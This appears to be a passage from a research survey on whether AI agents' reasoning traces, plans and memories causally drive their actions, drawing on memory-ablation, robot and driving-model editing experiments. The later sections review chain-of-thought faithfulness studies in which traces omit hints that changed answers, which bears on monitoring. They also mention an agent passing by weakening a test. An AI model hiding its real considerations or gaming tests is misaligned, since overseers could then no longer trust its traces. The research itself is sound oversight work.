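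This result fits the explanation but doesn't establish it. The researchers calculated the scores only for the prompt before the agent's final action, but a lesson about where to look for an object would matter most at the start. Slightly changing a token's numbers is also different from replacing a whole lesson. When the researchers emptied the lesson section, its score rose in the early layers, although no lesson remained for the model to use.

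The third proposed cause is that models often know enough to do a task without any memory. Zhao and colleagues tested this in ExpeL with two more sets of questions that require combining several facts. The table shows how many answers out of 100 were exactly correct.

| Condition | 2WikiMultiHopQA, Qwen3-32B | Musique, Qwen3-32B | 2WikiMultiHopQA, Qwen3-14B | Musique, Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
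| Unaltered | 62 | 48 | 60 | 37 |
| Raw: emptied | 65 | 43 | 58 | 42 |
| Raw: shuffled | 63 | 46 | 55 | 42 |
| Raw: irrelevant | 63 | 47 | 60 | 41 |
| Lessons: emptied | 63 | 47 | 60 | 34 |
| Lessons: corrupted | 64 | 44 | 58 | 44 |
| Lessons: irrelevant | 65 | 45 | 59 | 40 |
| Lessons: symbols | 64 | 45 | 56 | 44 |

No edit changed a score by more than seven points, and several scores rose. With only 100 questions, differences this small could easily be due to chance. The results support the third explanation for knowledge questions, where even raw experience had little effect. They can't explain the results on household tasks, where raw experience mattered a great deal but lessons did not.

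### What a steady success rate leaves open

Zhao and colleagues mainly measured task success, which can stay the same even when an agent's actions change. The Qwen3 system completed 105 household tasks with its lessons and 104 when symbols replaced the lessons. It may have searched the rooms in a different order in many tasks, or completed different tasks in the two conditions.

The ReasoningBank results are stronger evidence that the wording of lessons contributed little to success, because symbols worked about as well as real lessons. But removing the lessons lowered success, so something about the section still helped. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the presence of a block of text, or its style, may have been enough. If so, the section helped regardless of what the lessons said, and reading them would not explain the improvement.

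A researcher who only removed the lessons would have missed this distinction and attributed the effect to their content. As with plans, a researcher could test whether individual actions depend on that content by giving the agent one of two equally sensible lessons, such as searching the cabinets before the drawers or the reverse, and recording where it looks first.

### Writing new reasoning and keeping the old

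Memories can also come from earlier in the same task. In the file-lock task, Mouseli and Moayedi measured separately what an agent gains from reasoning before each command and from keeping its earlier reasoning in the prompt. With V as the violation rate, the two effects are

generation effect = V(no reasoning) − V(new reasoning, old deleted),
retention effect = V(new reasoning, old deleted) − V(new reasoning, old kept).

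For Qwen3-8B, the generation effect was 20.9 percentage points, while the retention effect was 0.5 points and could be due to chance. For Qwen3.5-9B, the effects were 10.4 and 1.4 points.

When Qwen3-8B's earlier reasoning stayed in its context, the model wrote about 3,600 characters per turn instead of 8,300, with a similar violation rate. The old text may have replaced some of the new reasoning. Keeping earlier reasoning raised Qwen3.5-9B's completion rate from 53% to 65% of episodes, mainly because the model more often left report.txt locked at the end.

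Mouseli and Moayedi took 400 saved decisions per model and varied how much of the agent's earlier output stayed in the prompt. Keeping more of this output helped much more when the agent could not reason before its next command. The table shows the number of violations.

| Model | Before the command | Earlier commands only | Earlier replies too | Earlier reasoning too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | No reasoning | 21 | 6 | 5 |
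| Qwen3-8B | New reasoning | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | No reasoning | 39 | 4 | 5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | New reasoning | 4 | 3 | 3 |

The replies did nearly as well as the full reasoning, perhaps because most included a short explanation. However, the agents that relied on text kept from earlier avoided violations partly by moving fewer files. Qwen3.5-9B made 24 safe moves of log files when it had all its earlier text but no new reasoning, compared with 67 when it had new reasoning and only its earlier commands.

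Keeping old reasoning also mattered more in longer episodes. The researchers doubled the length to sixteen turns and raised the number of lock changes from three to seven. Qwen3-8B then broke the rule in 28.5% of attempts without reasoning and 4.6% with new reasoning alone. Keeping the old reasoning as well lowered this to 1.7%, and the share of fully successful episodes rose from 66.7% to 74.7%.

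These experiments probably understate the value of memory in ordinary use, because the full history of observations and commands stayed in the prompt. If a program deletes old observations to save space, the agent's notes may be the only record of them.

### Notes that go out of date

Mouseli and Moayedi tested what happens when a change makes an agent's note wrong. They selected moments when the agent's last note about a file's lock was true and created two versions of each. In one version, they added a new message that a background job had toggled the lock, so the note was now wrong. The other version had no such message. For each model, they used 75 cases with a note that the file was unlocked and 75 with a note that it was locked.

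True notes prevented mistakes. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the locked file 19 times when the note saying it was locked was removed and 3 times when the note was kept. For Qwen3.5-9B, keeping the note reduced the number from 10 to 0.

Outdated notes led the agent to move locked files more often. When the note said "unlocked" but the file had since been locked, Qwen3-8B without reasoning moved it in 31 of 75 cases. When the researchers removed the agent's notes and kept only its commands, it did so in 10. The prompt included the message about the lock change either way. The agent's actions therefore depended on its notes, which made it safer when they were still true and less safe when they were outdated.

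The researchers measured how well the agents adjusted by calculating an update sensitivity, based on whether the announcement changed the decision about moving the file. A case scores 1 for a change in the right direction, −1 for a change in the wrong direction, and 0 for no change. With notes but no new reasoning, the average was 0.07 for Qwen3-8B and 0.11 for Qwen3.5-9B. With new reasoning, it rose to 0.33 and 0.31, respectively.

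New reasoning helped the agents take account of the announcement but did not always correct the mistake. Qwen3-8B still moved the newly locked file in 21 of 75 cases. In all 21, the file had been toggled before, and the model concluded in its reasoning that it was unlocked. It may have confused the new announcement with an earlier one. In a repeated test, unsafe moves fell from 26 to 13 when the researchers labeled each announcement with its place in the sequence and said that each was a separate event. The labels had no clear effect when the agent did not reason.

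A test that measures only dependence would score an agent higher for following an outdated note than for checking it against the later announcement. As with wrong reasoning, an agent may depend little on a memory either because it ignores the memory or because it has good reason to reject it.

### False memories

A memory can also mislead even when every record in it is accurate. Tran, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave*, call a memory false when an agent applies a belief from past examples to a situation the belief doesn't fit. In one example, every stored problem involved doubling a weekly total on Tuesday. A new problem also mentioned Tuesday but asked only for the combined total, which was 61. The model worked out that 61 was correct but answered 122.

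Their method, called FAME, tries to detect such cases from the model's activations before it answers. It keeps the memory fixed and changes the question. For a memory M with N examples and a new question q′, the shift in activations is

Δ(q′) = (1/N) Σ_i [ h(M₋ᵢ + q′) − h(M₋ᵢ + q_i) ],

where q_i is the question from example i, M₋ᵢ is the memory without that example, and h is the activations just before the answer. Each stored question thus takes a turn as the new question, to provide a comparison. FAME then measures how far the shift goes in a relevant direction, such as from "positive" to "negative".

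Whether a large shift is good depends on the question. Tran and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-3B sets of six film reviews in which every positive review carried the tag [!]. When a negative review carried the tag, the model should have adapted to the review, so they counted too small a shift as a sign of false memory. When a positive review lacked the tag, the model's judgment should have stayed the same, so they looked for too large a shift instead.

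The table compares the AUROC of FAME with that of the best other detection method in each test.

| Change in the new question | FAME | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Tag on negative film reviews | 0.922 | 0.782 |
| No tag on positive film reviews | 0.966 | 0.757 |
| Tweets instead of film reviews | 0.869 | 0.788 |
| Software versions that count backwards in memory | 0.762 | 0.652 |
| Mathematics: same cue, different calculation | 0.786 | 0.693 |
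| Mathematics: cue missing, same calculation | 0.790 | 0.705 |
| Mathematics: much larger numbers | 0.860 | 0.838 |
| Code for a particular library version | 0.716 | 0.665 |
| Reasoning puzzles: same cue, different context | 0.815 | 0.669 |
| Reasoning puzzles: cue missing | 0.861 | 0.837 |

In the first test, the size of the shift alone scored only 0.078, far below chance. Reversing the prediction would give 0.922, exactly FAME's score, so FAME's advantage in that test seems to come from the knowledge that the model should change its judgment, which the user has to supply.

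Most of these tests leave the memory unchanged, so they do not measure its causal effect. They show how activations respond to a new question and whether that response predicts a mistake. Tran and colleagues also argue that answers alone cannot reveal false memories, but their evidence is that the model was about equally confident in right and wrong answers, and they used the answers themselves to decide which cases involved a false memory. The tests covered single answers from small models rather than an agent's actions over a whole task.

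One experiment varied the number of stored examples and kept the question fixed. In another case with the Tuesday examples, the correct answer was 50, which the model gave with one to eight stored examples. With twelve or more, it doubled the total and answered 100. Across the mathematics problems, larger memories also increased the model's reliance on memory and led to more mistakes when an old cue appeared in a problem that needed a different calculation.

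The paper also uses the term "false memory" for the opposite failure. In the coding tests, all the stored examples used a function from the required version of a library, but the model sometimes reverted to another version it knew from training. Larger memories helped in these cases because following the memory was correct.

### Selecting memories by their measured effect

If memories can help or harm, a program could test each one before giving it to the agent. Srivastava (2026), in *Causal Intervention-Based Memory Selection for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, proposes such a method. It first retrieves candidates that seem relevant. For each candidate m, the model answers the question without any memory, with m, and with an altered version of m. If s is the score of an answer, then

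utility(m) = s(with m) − s(without memory),
stability(m) = s(with m) − s(with altered m).

The method keeps a memory if its utility is positive and its stability is at least zero. The term "stability" is confusing because a large positive value means that altering the memory removed much of its benefit. A memory that helps equally well after alteration has a stability of zero.

Srivastava tested the method on 87 questions about long conversations. The stored memories included 89 that supported the correct answers, 348 irrelevant ones and 54 plausible but misleading ones written for the test. GPT-4.1 answered the questions, and the final score combined fixed rules with GPT-5's judgment. The counts in the table were calculated from the published rates.

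| Method | Average score | Successful answers (of 87) | Misleading memories selected (of 54) | Memories per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured effect | 0.846 | 71 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Reflections on memories | 0.845 | 69 | 47 | 3 |
| Similar meaning | 0.839 | 68 | 53 | 3 |
| Links between words and topics | 0.824 | 66 | 51 | 3 |
| No memory | 0.429 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The usual approach, retrieving memories with a similar meaning, selected all but one of the misleading memories but led to only three fewer successful answers than the new method. GPT-4.1 evidently answered many questions correctly despite a misleading memory in its input. The paper calls the selection of such memories "adoption", but selecting a memory doesn't mean that the model relies on it.

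On average, supporting memories raised the score by 0.307, irrelevant ones lowered it by 0.009, and misleading ones lowered it by 0.033. Misleading memories may be more harmful than this small drop suggests, because the comparison was with answers given without any memory, which were almost always wrong already and had little room to get worse.

The method also used information that a working agent would not have. It scored the trial answers against the expected answer and used the data's labels to filter out memories marked as harmful. Its perfect record of avoiding misleading memories is therefore weak evidence of how it would do without labels. Testing candidates one at a time can also miss memories that help only in combination, and each test requires additional runs of the model.

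A working agent could still run the same comparisons without knowing the correct answer. The comparisons would show whether a memory changes what the agent does, but not whether the change is an improvement.

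## Editing the reasoning of robot controllers

A text agent can often find the facts in its plan, memories or reasoning elsewhere in its prompt, and a robot may also get them from its camera. A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a plain-language instruction, such as "turn on the stove", and outputs motor commands for a robot arm or a path for a car. Some of these models write a reasoning trace first, and developers say people can use the trace to check what the robot is about to do and edit the text to correct it.

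These models suit causal tests because a simulator records exactly how far the arm moved and how wide the gripper opened. Researchers can therefore measure an edit's effect even if the robot still completes the task. The image can also strongly influence the robot's actions, independently of the text. For example, the model can respond to an open drawer in the image whether or not its trace mentions the drawer.

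Two studies edited the reasoning of the same model, DeepThinkVLA, with seemingly conflicting results. The model has 2.9 billion parameters and controls a simulated robot arm. It writes a reasoning trace about the objects in view and the next movement, then produces ten motor commands at once. After the arm carries them out, the model receives new images and writes a new trace. In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) found that correct reasoning could let the robot succeed even when its instruction was wrong. In *When Reasoning Helps Action*, Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that correcting the reasoning made almost no difference to success.

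### Restoring the right reasoning

Trinh and colleagues used LIBERO-Goal, a set of ten tasks on one simulated tabletop, such as turning on the stove or putting the bowl on a plate. All ten are possible in the same scene, so the image doesn't show which one the robot should do.

A program replaced the object names in the instruction, the reasoning or both. For example, "turn on the stove" became "turn on the cream cheese box". The table shows how often the robot achieved the original goal, with 600 episodes per row.

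| Instruction | Reasoning | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The model's own | 97.3 |
| Correct | The model's own, with object names replaced | 76.5 |
| Object names replaced | Written from the altered instruction | 11.5 |
| Object names replaced | Written from the correct instruction | 59.3 |

For the last row, the researchers ran the model twice at each step. In the first run, the model received the correct instruction and produced reasoning about the current image. In the second, it received the altered instruction together with that reasoning, and produced the motor commands.

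The last two rows have the same instructions and starting positions, so the 47.8-point difference comes from the reasoning. All ten tasks improved, by 10 points (putting the wine bottle on the rack) to 86.7 points (turning on the stove). The original goal was not stated anywhere else in the input, so this is strong evidence that the commands depended on the content of the reasoning.

In the table, replacing correct reasoning with wrong reasoning lowered performance by 20.8 points when the instruction was correct and by 47.8 points when it was wrong. The two drops are not perfectly comparable because the wrong reasoning came from a program in one case and from the model in the other.

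Before running the last condition, the researchers predicted that success would be 5 to 15 points below the normal rate, but it was 38 points below. The correct reasoning recovered more than half of the success lost to the altered instruction. Even so, the instruction still had considerable influence, or the conflict between the two texts itself lowered success.

The size of the rescue is harder to interpret than its direction. Supplying the right reasoning also removed the wrong reasoning, and only a run with the altered instruction and no reasoning could separate the two effects. Many of the replacement names also referred to objects that were not on the table, so the altered instruction was often impossible to carry out. Inserting the text also duplicated the markers around the reasoning. The researchers checked the effect on only one set of commands, where the first command changed by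 at most 0.024, about a quarter of its largest movement component. The duplicate markers contain no information about which goal to pursue, but they may have made the robot clumsier.

Recordings of five episodes suggest that wrong reasoning is most likely to make the robot fail when it names an object in the scene. The instruction was to turn on the stove, but the program had replaced the stove in the reasoning with another object. The robot succeeded when that object was a basket, a moka pot or milk, none of which was in the scene. It failed both times the object was the cream cheese, which was on the table. In one of those failures, the trace included "Turn the knob on the cream cheese", and the robot never touched the stove's knob.

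### Corrections that did not help

Karnik and colleagues tested a version of DeepThinkVLA further trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Their tasks came from LIBERO-Plus, which adds new textures, lighting and distracting objects to LIBERO-Goal and three related sets of tasks.

They trained a second model to predict, from the images and an unfinished trace, whether the finished trace would be correct. When it predicted a poor trace, this model shifted the choice of the next word towards better continuations. As judged by a language model, correct claims about whether the gripper was holding something rose from 69.3% to 90.2%, and correct choices of the next action rose from 68.8% to 85.9%. The success rate over 1,509 episodes barely changed, from 78.9% to 78.3%. The outcome changed in 145 episodes, 68 from failure to success and 77 from success to failure.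 Some of these changes may be due to random sampling of the reasoning.

In a second experiment, the researchers replaced the reasoning in 100 episodes and left the instruction unchanged. The last column shows how often the gripper command differed from the one in the original run.

| Reasoning | Success (%) | Different gripper command (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 86 | 0 |
| Corrected | 89 | 19.1 |
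| Claims about the grasp reversed | 87 | 26.7 |
| Object identities changed | 87 | 25.8 |
| Spatial claims reversed | 88 | 24.2 |
| Choice of action reversed | 91 | 18.8 |
| Gibberish | 90 | 22.2 |
| None | 91 | 18.6 |

No edit changed the success rate by a statistically significant amount, and the results rule out effects much larger than 10 points in either direction. One edit reversed the choice of action, turning "grasp" into "release". A robot that followed this reasoning would have failed most of its tasks, but the edit changed the gripper commands less often than gibberish did. Under every edit, the distance the gripper moved towards its target differed from the original run by at most 1.3 millimeters on average.

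So the commands depended on the text, but not in the way its words would suggest. Some of the differences in the last column probably built up over the episode, because an edit that moves the arm slightly also changes the images the robot sees next. This buildup would help explain why very different edits gave such similar figures.

Karnik and colleagues also compared what the model wrote about grasping or releasing with how the gripper's fingers then moved. Without steering, the fingers moved as stated in 9.0% of cases, moved the opposite way in 14.9%, and moved no more than 2 millimeters in the remaining 76.1%. Many of the cases with little or no movement may be harmless, because the model can write about a grasp while the hand is still moving toward the object. The contradictions are harder to explain this way. After the model wrote that it would release something, the fingers closed in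 23.7% of cases and opened in 8.7%.

With steering, the share of matching movements rose to 14.0%, and contradictions fell to 10.4%. The fingers moved about as often as before, so the text may simply have become a better description of movements the robot would have made anyway.

### How far redundancy explains the conflict

The clearest difference between the studies is that Karnik and colleagues kept the correct instruction in the input. The model could read the goal there and see in the images whether its gripper held anything, so it had another source for most of the information they changed in the reasoning. In the rescue experiment, the altered instruction no longer named the goal, so the model could find it only in the reasoning.

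In earlier runs that also fit the redundancy explanation, Trinh and colleagues replaced object names in the reasoning but left the instruction correct. Success fell by 19.3 points on LIBERO-Goal, 6.2 on LIBERO-Spatial, 4.7 on LIBERO-Long and 3.2 on LIBERO-Object. In LIBERO-Spatial, the robot always puts a bowl on a plate, and the instruction specifies which of two identical bowls to use. In LIBERO-Long, the task can usually be inferred from the scene, and in LIBERO-Object, the robot always puts something in a basket.

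In the full LIBERO-Plus test, 390 of the 1,509 episodes came from the Goal tasks. If the 100 episodes with replaced reasoning had the same mix, these figures suggest that false object names should have lowered success by about 8 points. Karnik and colleagues measured a gain of 1 point, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 5 to a gain of 7. The mix of tasks therefore explains much of the disagreement but perhaps not all of it, and the paper does not report the actual mix.

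Differences between the edits may account for the rest. Trinh and colleagues replaced every object name in the trace, whereas the other team changed only one type of claim and left traces without such a claim unchanged. The duplicate markers may also have caused part of the loss in the first study.

The studies agree more closely about which parts of the reasoning matter. Trinh and colleagues also shuffled the sentences, reversed direction words, inserted random tokens, added padding and had a language model write plausible but wrong reasoning, but replacing object names did the most damage. Karnik and colleagues cite an earlier version of that work as showing that the motor commands were sensitive to object names but not to spatial terms or the order of the steps. DeepThinkVLA's trace seems to work mainly as a label for the target. A reader can learn something about where the arm will go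 from a word like "stove", but little about what the gripper will do from a word like "release".

This could also explain why the gripper so often contradicted the text. If the gripper commands mostly follow the images, they will contradict the reasoning whenever the reasoning misdescribes the images. The judging model found an error in 42.8% of the unsteered traces.

Other robot models may weigh their inputs differently. Trinh and colleagues describe an experiment on a model called GraspVLA that paired its reasoning for one task with the instruction for a different task. The robot completed the task in the reasoning in 94.2% of trials and never completed the task in the instruction.

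### A score for redundancy

*Reasoning as a Distribution* proposes a way to measure redundancy before testing whether a robot uses its plan. The researchers train a simple classifier to predict the decision y from c, the model's internal summary of the image and instruction. The score is

R = 1 − H(y | c) / ln m,

where m is the number of possible decisions and H(y | c) is the classifier's average prediction error on new scenes, measured as cross-entropy. Suppose the robot has to choose between two bowls. If the classifier can only guess, it gives the right bowl a probability of 0.5, H is ln 2 and R is 0. If it always gives the right bowl a probability of 0.9, H is about 0.105 and R is about 0.85. A high score means that the plan adds little to what the model can already tell from its other inputs.

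The plans in this study are latent, meaning short lists of numbers that a person cannot read. A program converts them into eight extra tokens in the model's input. The researchers could still direct the robot to either bowl by changing the plan when the instruction named neither.

The robot first trained on recordings of its usual behavior, in which the scene often predicted the choice of bowl. The redundancy score was 0.47. When the plan called for the first bowl, the robot went to it in 89.7% of the episodes in which it grasped a bowl. When the plan called for the second, it went there in only 29.4%, so it mostly kept to its habit. Changing the plan from the second bowl to the first raised the share of first-bowl choices by 19 percentage points.

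The researchers then replaced these recordings with pairs that showed the same scene but opposite choices. The image no longer predicted the decision, and the score fell to 0. The robot now followed the two plans in 97.4% and 67.2% of cases, and changing the plan shifted the choice by 65 points. The effect increased in all six training runs. Across five mixtures of the two kinds of recordings, the effect rose steadily from 24 to 64 points as redundancy fell.

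Hiding the target partway through a task also made plans more useful. The success rate of a robot that kept its earlier plan was then up to 28 percentage points higher than that of the same model without a plan. But in the bowl experiment, adding plans made the robot grasp a bowl less often. The researchers had also predicted four effect sizes in advance, and all four predictions were wrong.

The results may not apply to written plans. In another experiment in the same paper, the robot had to choose between two cubes. Changing the latent plan shifted its choice by 54 points, while a choice stated in words by a language-based reasoning model shifted it by 2.

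The score describes the information available in the training data, which does not determine what a model learns to use. DeepThinkVLA's reasoning normally repeats the goal in its instruction, so it would probably score as highly redundant. But the model followed the reasoning when it conflicted with the instruction. If two sources always agree during training, a model can learn to draw on both. Training on scenes that separate the plan from the image encourages a robot to use its plan, but redundant training data doesn't guarantee that the robot will ignore the plan.

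### The same right turn for every image

In driving, a single false trace can have a much larger effect than any edit to DeepThinkVLA's reasoning that left the instruction intact. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* tested a model on navigating underground parking garages, for instance by following signs to an exit or elevator. The model was given the fixed trace mentioned earlier, which ended with the decision to turn right for every image. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its answers that are correct with the share of correct answers it finds, fell from 72.14% to 11.84%.

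To test whether the model had only copied the words "turn right", the researchers let it write its own reasoning about each image and then reversed the direction words, leaving everything else unchanged. The F1 score was 16.80%. They inferred that the model follows the conclusion of its reasoning and does not merely match words.

This control does not rule out copying, because it reverses the words the model could copy. In one of the paper's examples, the edited trace still mentions a left-turn sign for the elevator but ends with the decision to turn right. A model that worked from the sign would turn left, while one that copied the last sentence would turn right. A better control would reverse the description of the sign and delete the sentence that states the decision.

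A second task gives more reason to suspect copying. Here the model also had to output the coordinates of a path, which the reasoning did not contain. The average distance from the correct path rose only from 1.83 to 2.00 meters with the fixed trace. With reversed directions it was 1.88 meters, although fewer of these traces contained direction words to reverse. The researchers also ran a filler test, which measures

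c_r = log p(d | v, p, r) − log p(d | v, p, r′),

where d is the correct decision, v the image, p the instruction, r the reasoning and r′ padding of the same length. The average was 1.81 for the turns and 0.09 for the paths. The reasoning therefore strongly affected the choice it named but had little effect on the path, much as DeepThinkVLA's reasoning affected the target more than the movements.

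### Acting first and explaining afterwards

The researchers also trained models to decide first and explain afterwards. The navigation and path models are the same as above. The third row shows OpenVLA, a model for robot arms, on 90 household tasks.

| Task | No reasoning | Reasoning first | Action first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, F1 (%) | 73.49 | 72.14 | 74.50 |
| Path, average error (m) | 1.82 | 1.83 | 1.80 |
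| Robot arm, success (%) | 62.0 | 67.1 | 69.2 |

Acting first gave the best result on every task, though the differences on the driving tasks were small. The models in each row had different training, so the table does not show the effect of order alone. A model trained on both orders allows a better comparison because its parameters stay the same. It scored 71.71% on navigation when it reasoned first and 74.04% when it acted first.

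Reasoning before acting sometimes helps. It raised the navigation score of a model with much less driving training from 63.73% to 68.89%. The more capable model scored 73.85% with reasoning, slightly better than without it, when its training examples contained shorter reasoning limited to relevant observations.

An explanation written after the action cannot have caused it. Yet the models that acted first did better than those trained without reasoning, probably because learning to explain decisions improved how they processed images. Training on reasoning can therefore improve a robot even if the reasoning it writes doesn't influence its actions. Acting first is also faster, since the navigation decision takes 3 tokens and the reasoning about 130, but nobody can then correct the action by editing the explanation.

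### Reasoning that helps and reasoning that reflects the decision

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola et al., 2026) calls reasoning functional if it improves performance and faithful if it reflects the process that produced the action. Reasoning can have either property without the other.

One study compared two versions of Alpamayo, a driving model that writes reasoning before it outputs a path. One version had learned only from examples, and the other had also been trained with reinforcement learning to drive better. An annotator judged whether each version's reasoning matched the image in 200 scenes. The reinforcement learning often brought the path closer to a human driver's even when the reasoning had not changed or had become worse. The car's sideways position improved most reliably when the reasoning had improved too.

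This evidence is weak because the 200 scenes were divided into several small groups and the researchers did not edit any reasoning. It suggests that training can improve driving without improving the text, but the text may still influence the driving.

Karnik and colleagues tested that influence by steering the reasoning of a later version, Alpamayo 1.5, with the method they used on DeepThinkVLA. In one scene, the car was approaching a yellow left-turn arrow, but its reasoning was based on the green light for traffic going straight and called for accelerating. When the researchers substituted reasoning that called for stopping, the car slowed down, and the average error of its best predicted path fell from 8.83 to 2.02 meters.

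Over 888 simulated drives, steering raised the share of correct traces from 75.9% to 90.0% in a separate check and reduced the average largest deviation from the recorded path from 28.04 to 26.38 meters. The collision rate fell from 16.22% to 15.32%, which could be due to chance. The researchers emphasize a larger drop, from 15.33% to 10.67%, on 300 difficult drives. They chose those drives because the unsteered car had strayed more than 30 meters from the recorded path, and drives selected for bad results tend to go better on a second run even without steering. Picking the best of four complete traces instead of steering also reduced the deviation on these drives but left the collision rate at 15.33%, so selection alone is unlikely to explain the drop in collisions with steering.

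On the difficult drives, steering raised the number of statements about braking from 2,701 to 6,066, and the car's total drop in speed after such statements nearly tripled. Most of that increase would occur even if the car braked as before and the text just mentioned braking more often. The reductions in path error are better evidence that the reasoning affected the driving, because they do not depend on how often the text mentions braking.

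Foutter and colleagues also define faithfulness causally. Changing one step of the reasoning should change the later steps and the action accordingly, and the image should affect the action only through the reasoning. For example, replacing "keep lane" with "turn right" should make the car turn right. In the strictest form of this definition, the car's path depends only on the last step of the reasoning. No useful driving model could meet that standard, because a car turning right still has to use its camera image to follow the curb.

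Testing this definition requires edits to each trace, which is impractical during training. The researchers therefore train a second model, Pinocchio, to check whether the parts of a trace fit together. It compares five pairs: the image and the scene description, the description and the justification, the justification and the chosen maneuver, the maneuver and the path, and the justification and the path. With a score of 1 for a consistent pair and 0 otherwise,

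consistency = R₁ × R₂ × R₃ × R₄ × R₅,

so a single contradiction makes the whole trace inconsistent. Foutter and colleagues show that a fully faithful trace must pass all five checks, but passing them does not make a trace faithful, because the car may have chosen its path directly from the image.

Training with Pinocchio improved the paper's measure of faithfulness by 4% over a method that rewards agreement between reasoning and action, and by 18% over training on path error alone. The researchers also edited images to create rare situations, such as a fallen tree blocking the lane. If the car changes lanes because of the tree, removing the tree should make the car go straight. By their measure, the new model responded to such changes 1.6 times as strongly as an existing one.

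They present the edited images as a direct test of whether the stated reasons cause the action. But removing the tree changes the input to both the reasoning and the action, so both could respond correctly even if the car never used its reasoning. To test whether the reasoning itself affects the action, a researcher could remove the tree from the image, keep the reasoning trace that mentions it, and see whether the car still changes lanes.

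## What the tests say about text as an explanation

If the car still changed lanes after the tree was removed from the image, that would mean its trace had influenced its path. People who read a trace as an explanation usually assume more. They may assume that the action would not have happened without the text, that the text states the considerations behind the action, or that it will do so again in untested situations.

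| Claim | Meaning | Typical test |
|---|---|---|
| Influence | Changing the text changes the action or its probability | Swap, inserted mistake |
| Need | Without the text, the agent would act differently | Removal, filler |
| Disclosure | The text states the considerations that led to the action | Add a known influence and see whether the text mentions it |
| Generality | The text will also state them in new situations | Repeat the other tests in varied situations |

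A text can influence an action even when the agent would have taken the same action without it. For example, the bug-fixing agent's note and the error message might both name line 412. The agent may then still edit line 412 if a researcher deletes the note, but edit line 380 if the researcher changes the note to name that line. Cox and colleagues found this pattern on questions about anachronisms.

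An action can also depend on a text that leaves out something important. For example, an agent may have to work through several settings in writing before it can find the right patch. Its reasoning records this work, but not that the agent looked at the function it patched only because a comment in the bug report named it as the cause. The repair fails without the reasoning, so a removal test clearly shows that the repair depends on it, yet someone who reads the reasoning never learns about the comment.

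Finally, a developer might check a hundred repairs in which the agent could pass the tests only by fixing the bug, and find that every trace gave the real considerations. That result is weak evidence that the trace would also do so for a repair where the agent could pass by weakening a test. The 2023 tests by Lanham and colleagues showed that even the influence of written reasoning on a model's answers varies greatly between tasks.

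### Influences that traces leave out

In the best-known sceptical argument, Turpin and colleagues argued in 2023 that written reasoning is systematically unfaithful because it omits cues in the prompt that change the answer, as Zaman and Srivastava recount in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025). Chen and colleagues used the same kind of test in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They still considered written reasoning useful for monitoring, but warned against relying on it alone.

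In a typical test, a model first answers a multiple-choice question with B. The researcher then adds "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C", and the model answers C. Its trace gives reasons for C but never mentions the professor. Nothing else in the prompt changed, so the trace omits something that affected the answer. The researcher can tell only because they added the hint. Someone reading an ordinary trace doesn't know what influenced the answer, so they can't check whether the trace left anything out.

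How often a model acknowledges a hint that influenced it depends on the model, the hint and whether one reads its reasoning or its final answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint had influenced one of 12 openly available reasoning models. In 55.4% of them, the reasoning acknowledged the hint but the answer shown to the user did not. In 0.5%, only the answer acknowledged it, and in 11.8%, neither did. By subtraction, the reasoning acknowledged the hint in about 88% of cases and the answer in about a third. People who see only the final answer would therefore miss most of these acknowledgments.

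Traces can also omit things when nobody has planted a hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) collected traces with a clearly illogical step that the model presented as sound, then asked the same models in a separate session to look for such steps. Claude 3.7 Sonnet flagged a step in all 13 of its questions with a human-verified error, but also in 40 of the other 56. The paper suggests that the strongest models are aware of these errors, but Claude may have caught all 13 only because it flags steps readily.

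### Does a missing hint make a trace unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava accept that traces omit hints, but argue that this makes them incomplete rather than unfaithful. A short text must omit most of what happens in a large network, so it may describe part of the process correctly without mentioning the hint. They tested this on three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters and three sets of questions. The hint was a professor's opinion, an answer hidden in XML code, or black squares that marked the correct option in worked examples and the suggested option in the question.

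The researchers first repeated the usual test. In every combination of model, questions and hint, at least 80% of the traces where the model switched to the hinted answer did not mention the hint. When the hint was the XML code or the black squares, nearly all of them left it out. The researchers then applied other measures to the traces that failed this test.

| Measure | Procedure | What a positive result shows |
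|---|---|---|
| Hint mention | Add a hint that changes the answer, then read the trace | The trace reports one known influence |
| Filler | Replace the trace with three dots | The answer needed the trace |
| Unlearning | Train the model to forget one step, then ask again without reasoning | The answer relies on knowledge related to that step |
| Repeated sampling | Draw several traces that end in the hinted answer | At least one of them mentions the hint |
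| Indirect effect | Put the trace into a prompt without the hint | The trace makes the hinted answer more likely |

When filler replaced the reasoning, more than 20% of the failed traces counted as faithful in many settings, and 60% did for the smallest model with the black squares. In these cases, the model stopped giving the hinted answer even though the hint was still in the prompt, so the trace was needed to produce that answer. But the hint seems to have worked through text that never mentioned it, so someone reading the trace would not learn of the hint's influence.

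In the unlearning test, at least half of the traces that could be evaluated for the smallest model contained a step that affected the answer. The test applies only when the model gives the same answer with and without its reasoning, so it covers only cases where the model didn't need the written text. A positive result suggests that the trace describes knowledge the model used, but it doesn't show that writing the trace had any effect. Forgetting one step may also have damaged related knowledge.

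For repeated sampling, the researchers generated 128 traces per question. If n of them end in the hinted answer and c of those mention the hint, the chance that at least one of k traces mentions it is

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k traces from n. For the 4-billion-parameter Gemma model and the professor's opinion, this reached almost 0.9 with 16 traces. The two Llama models stayed below 0.5, and with the other two hints more traces hardly helped.

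The score rises with k whenever a model mentions the hint in only some of its traces. A model that did so at random in 13% of its traces would score 0.89 with 16 traces. Occasional faithfulness at random can therefore produce the rise, although Zaman and Srivastava argue that it would not and take the rise as a sign of incompleteness. A flat curve fits a model that almost never mentions that kind of hint. The score for a single trace is the relevant one, because a person overseeing an agent reads the one trace that came before the action.

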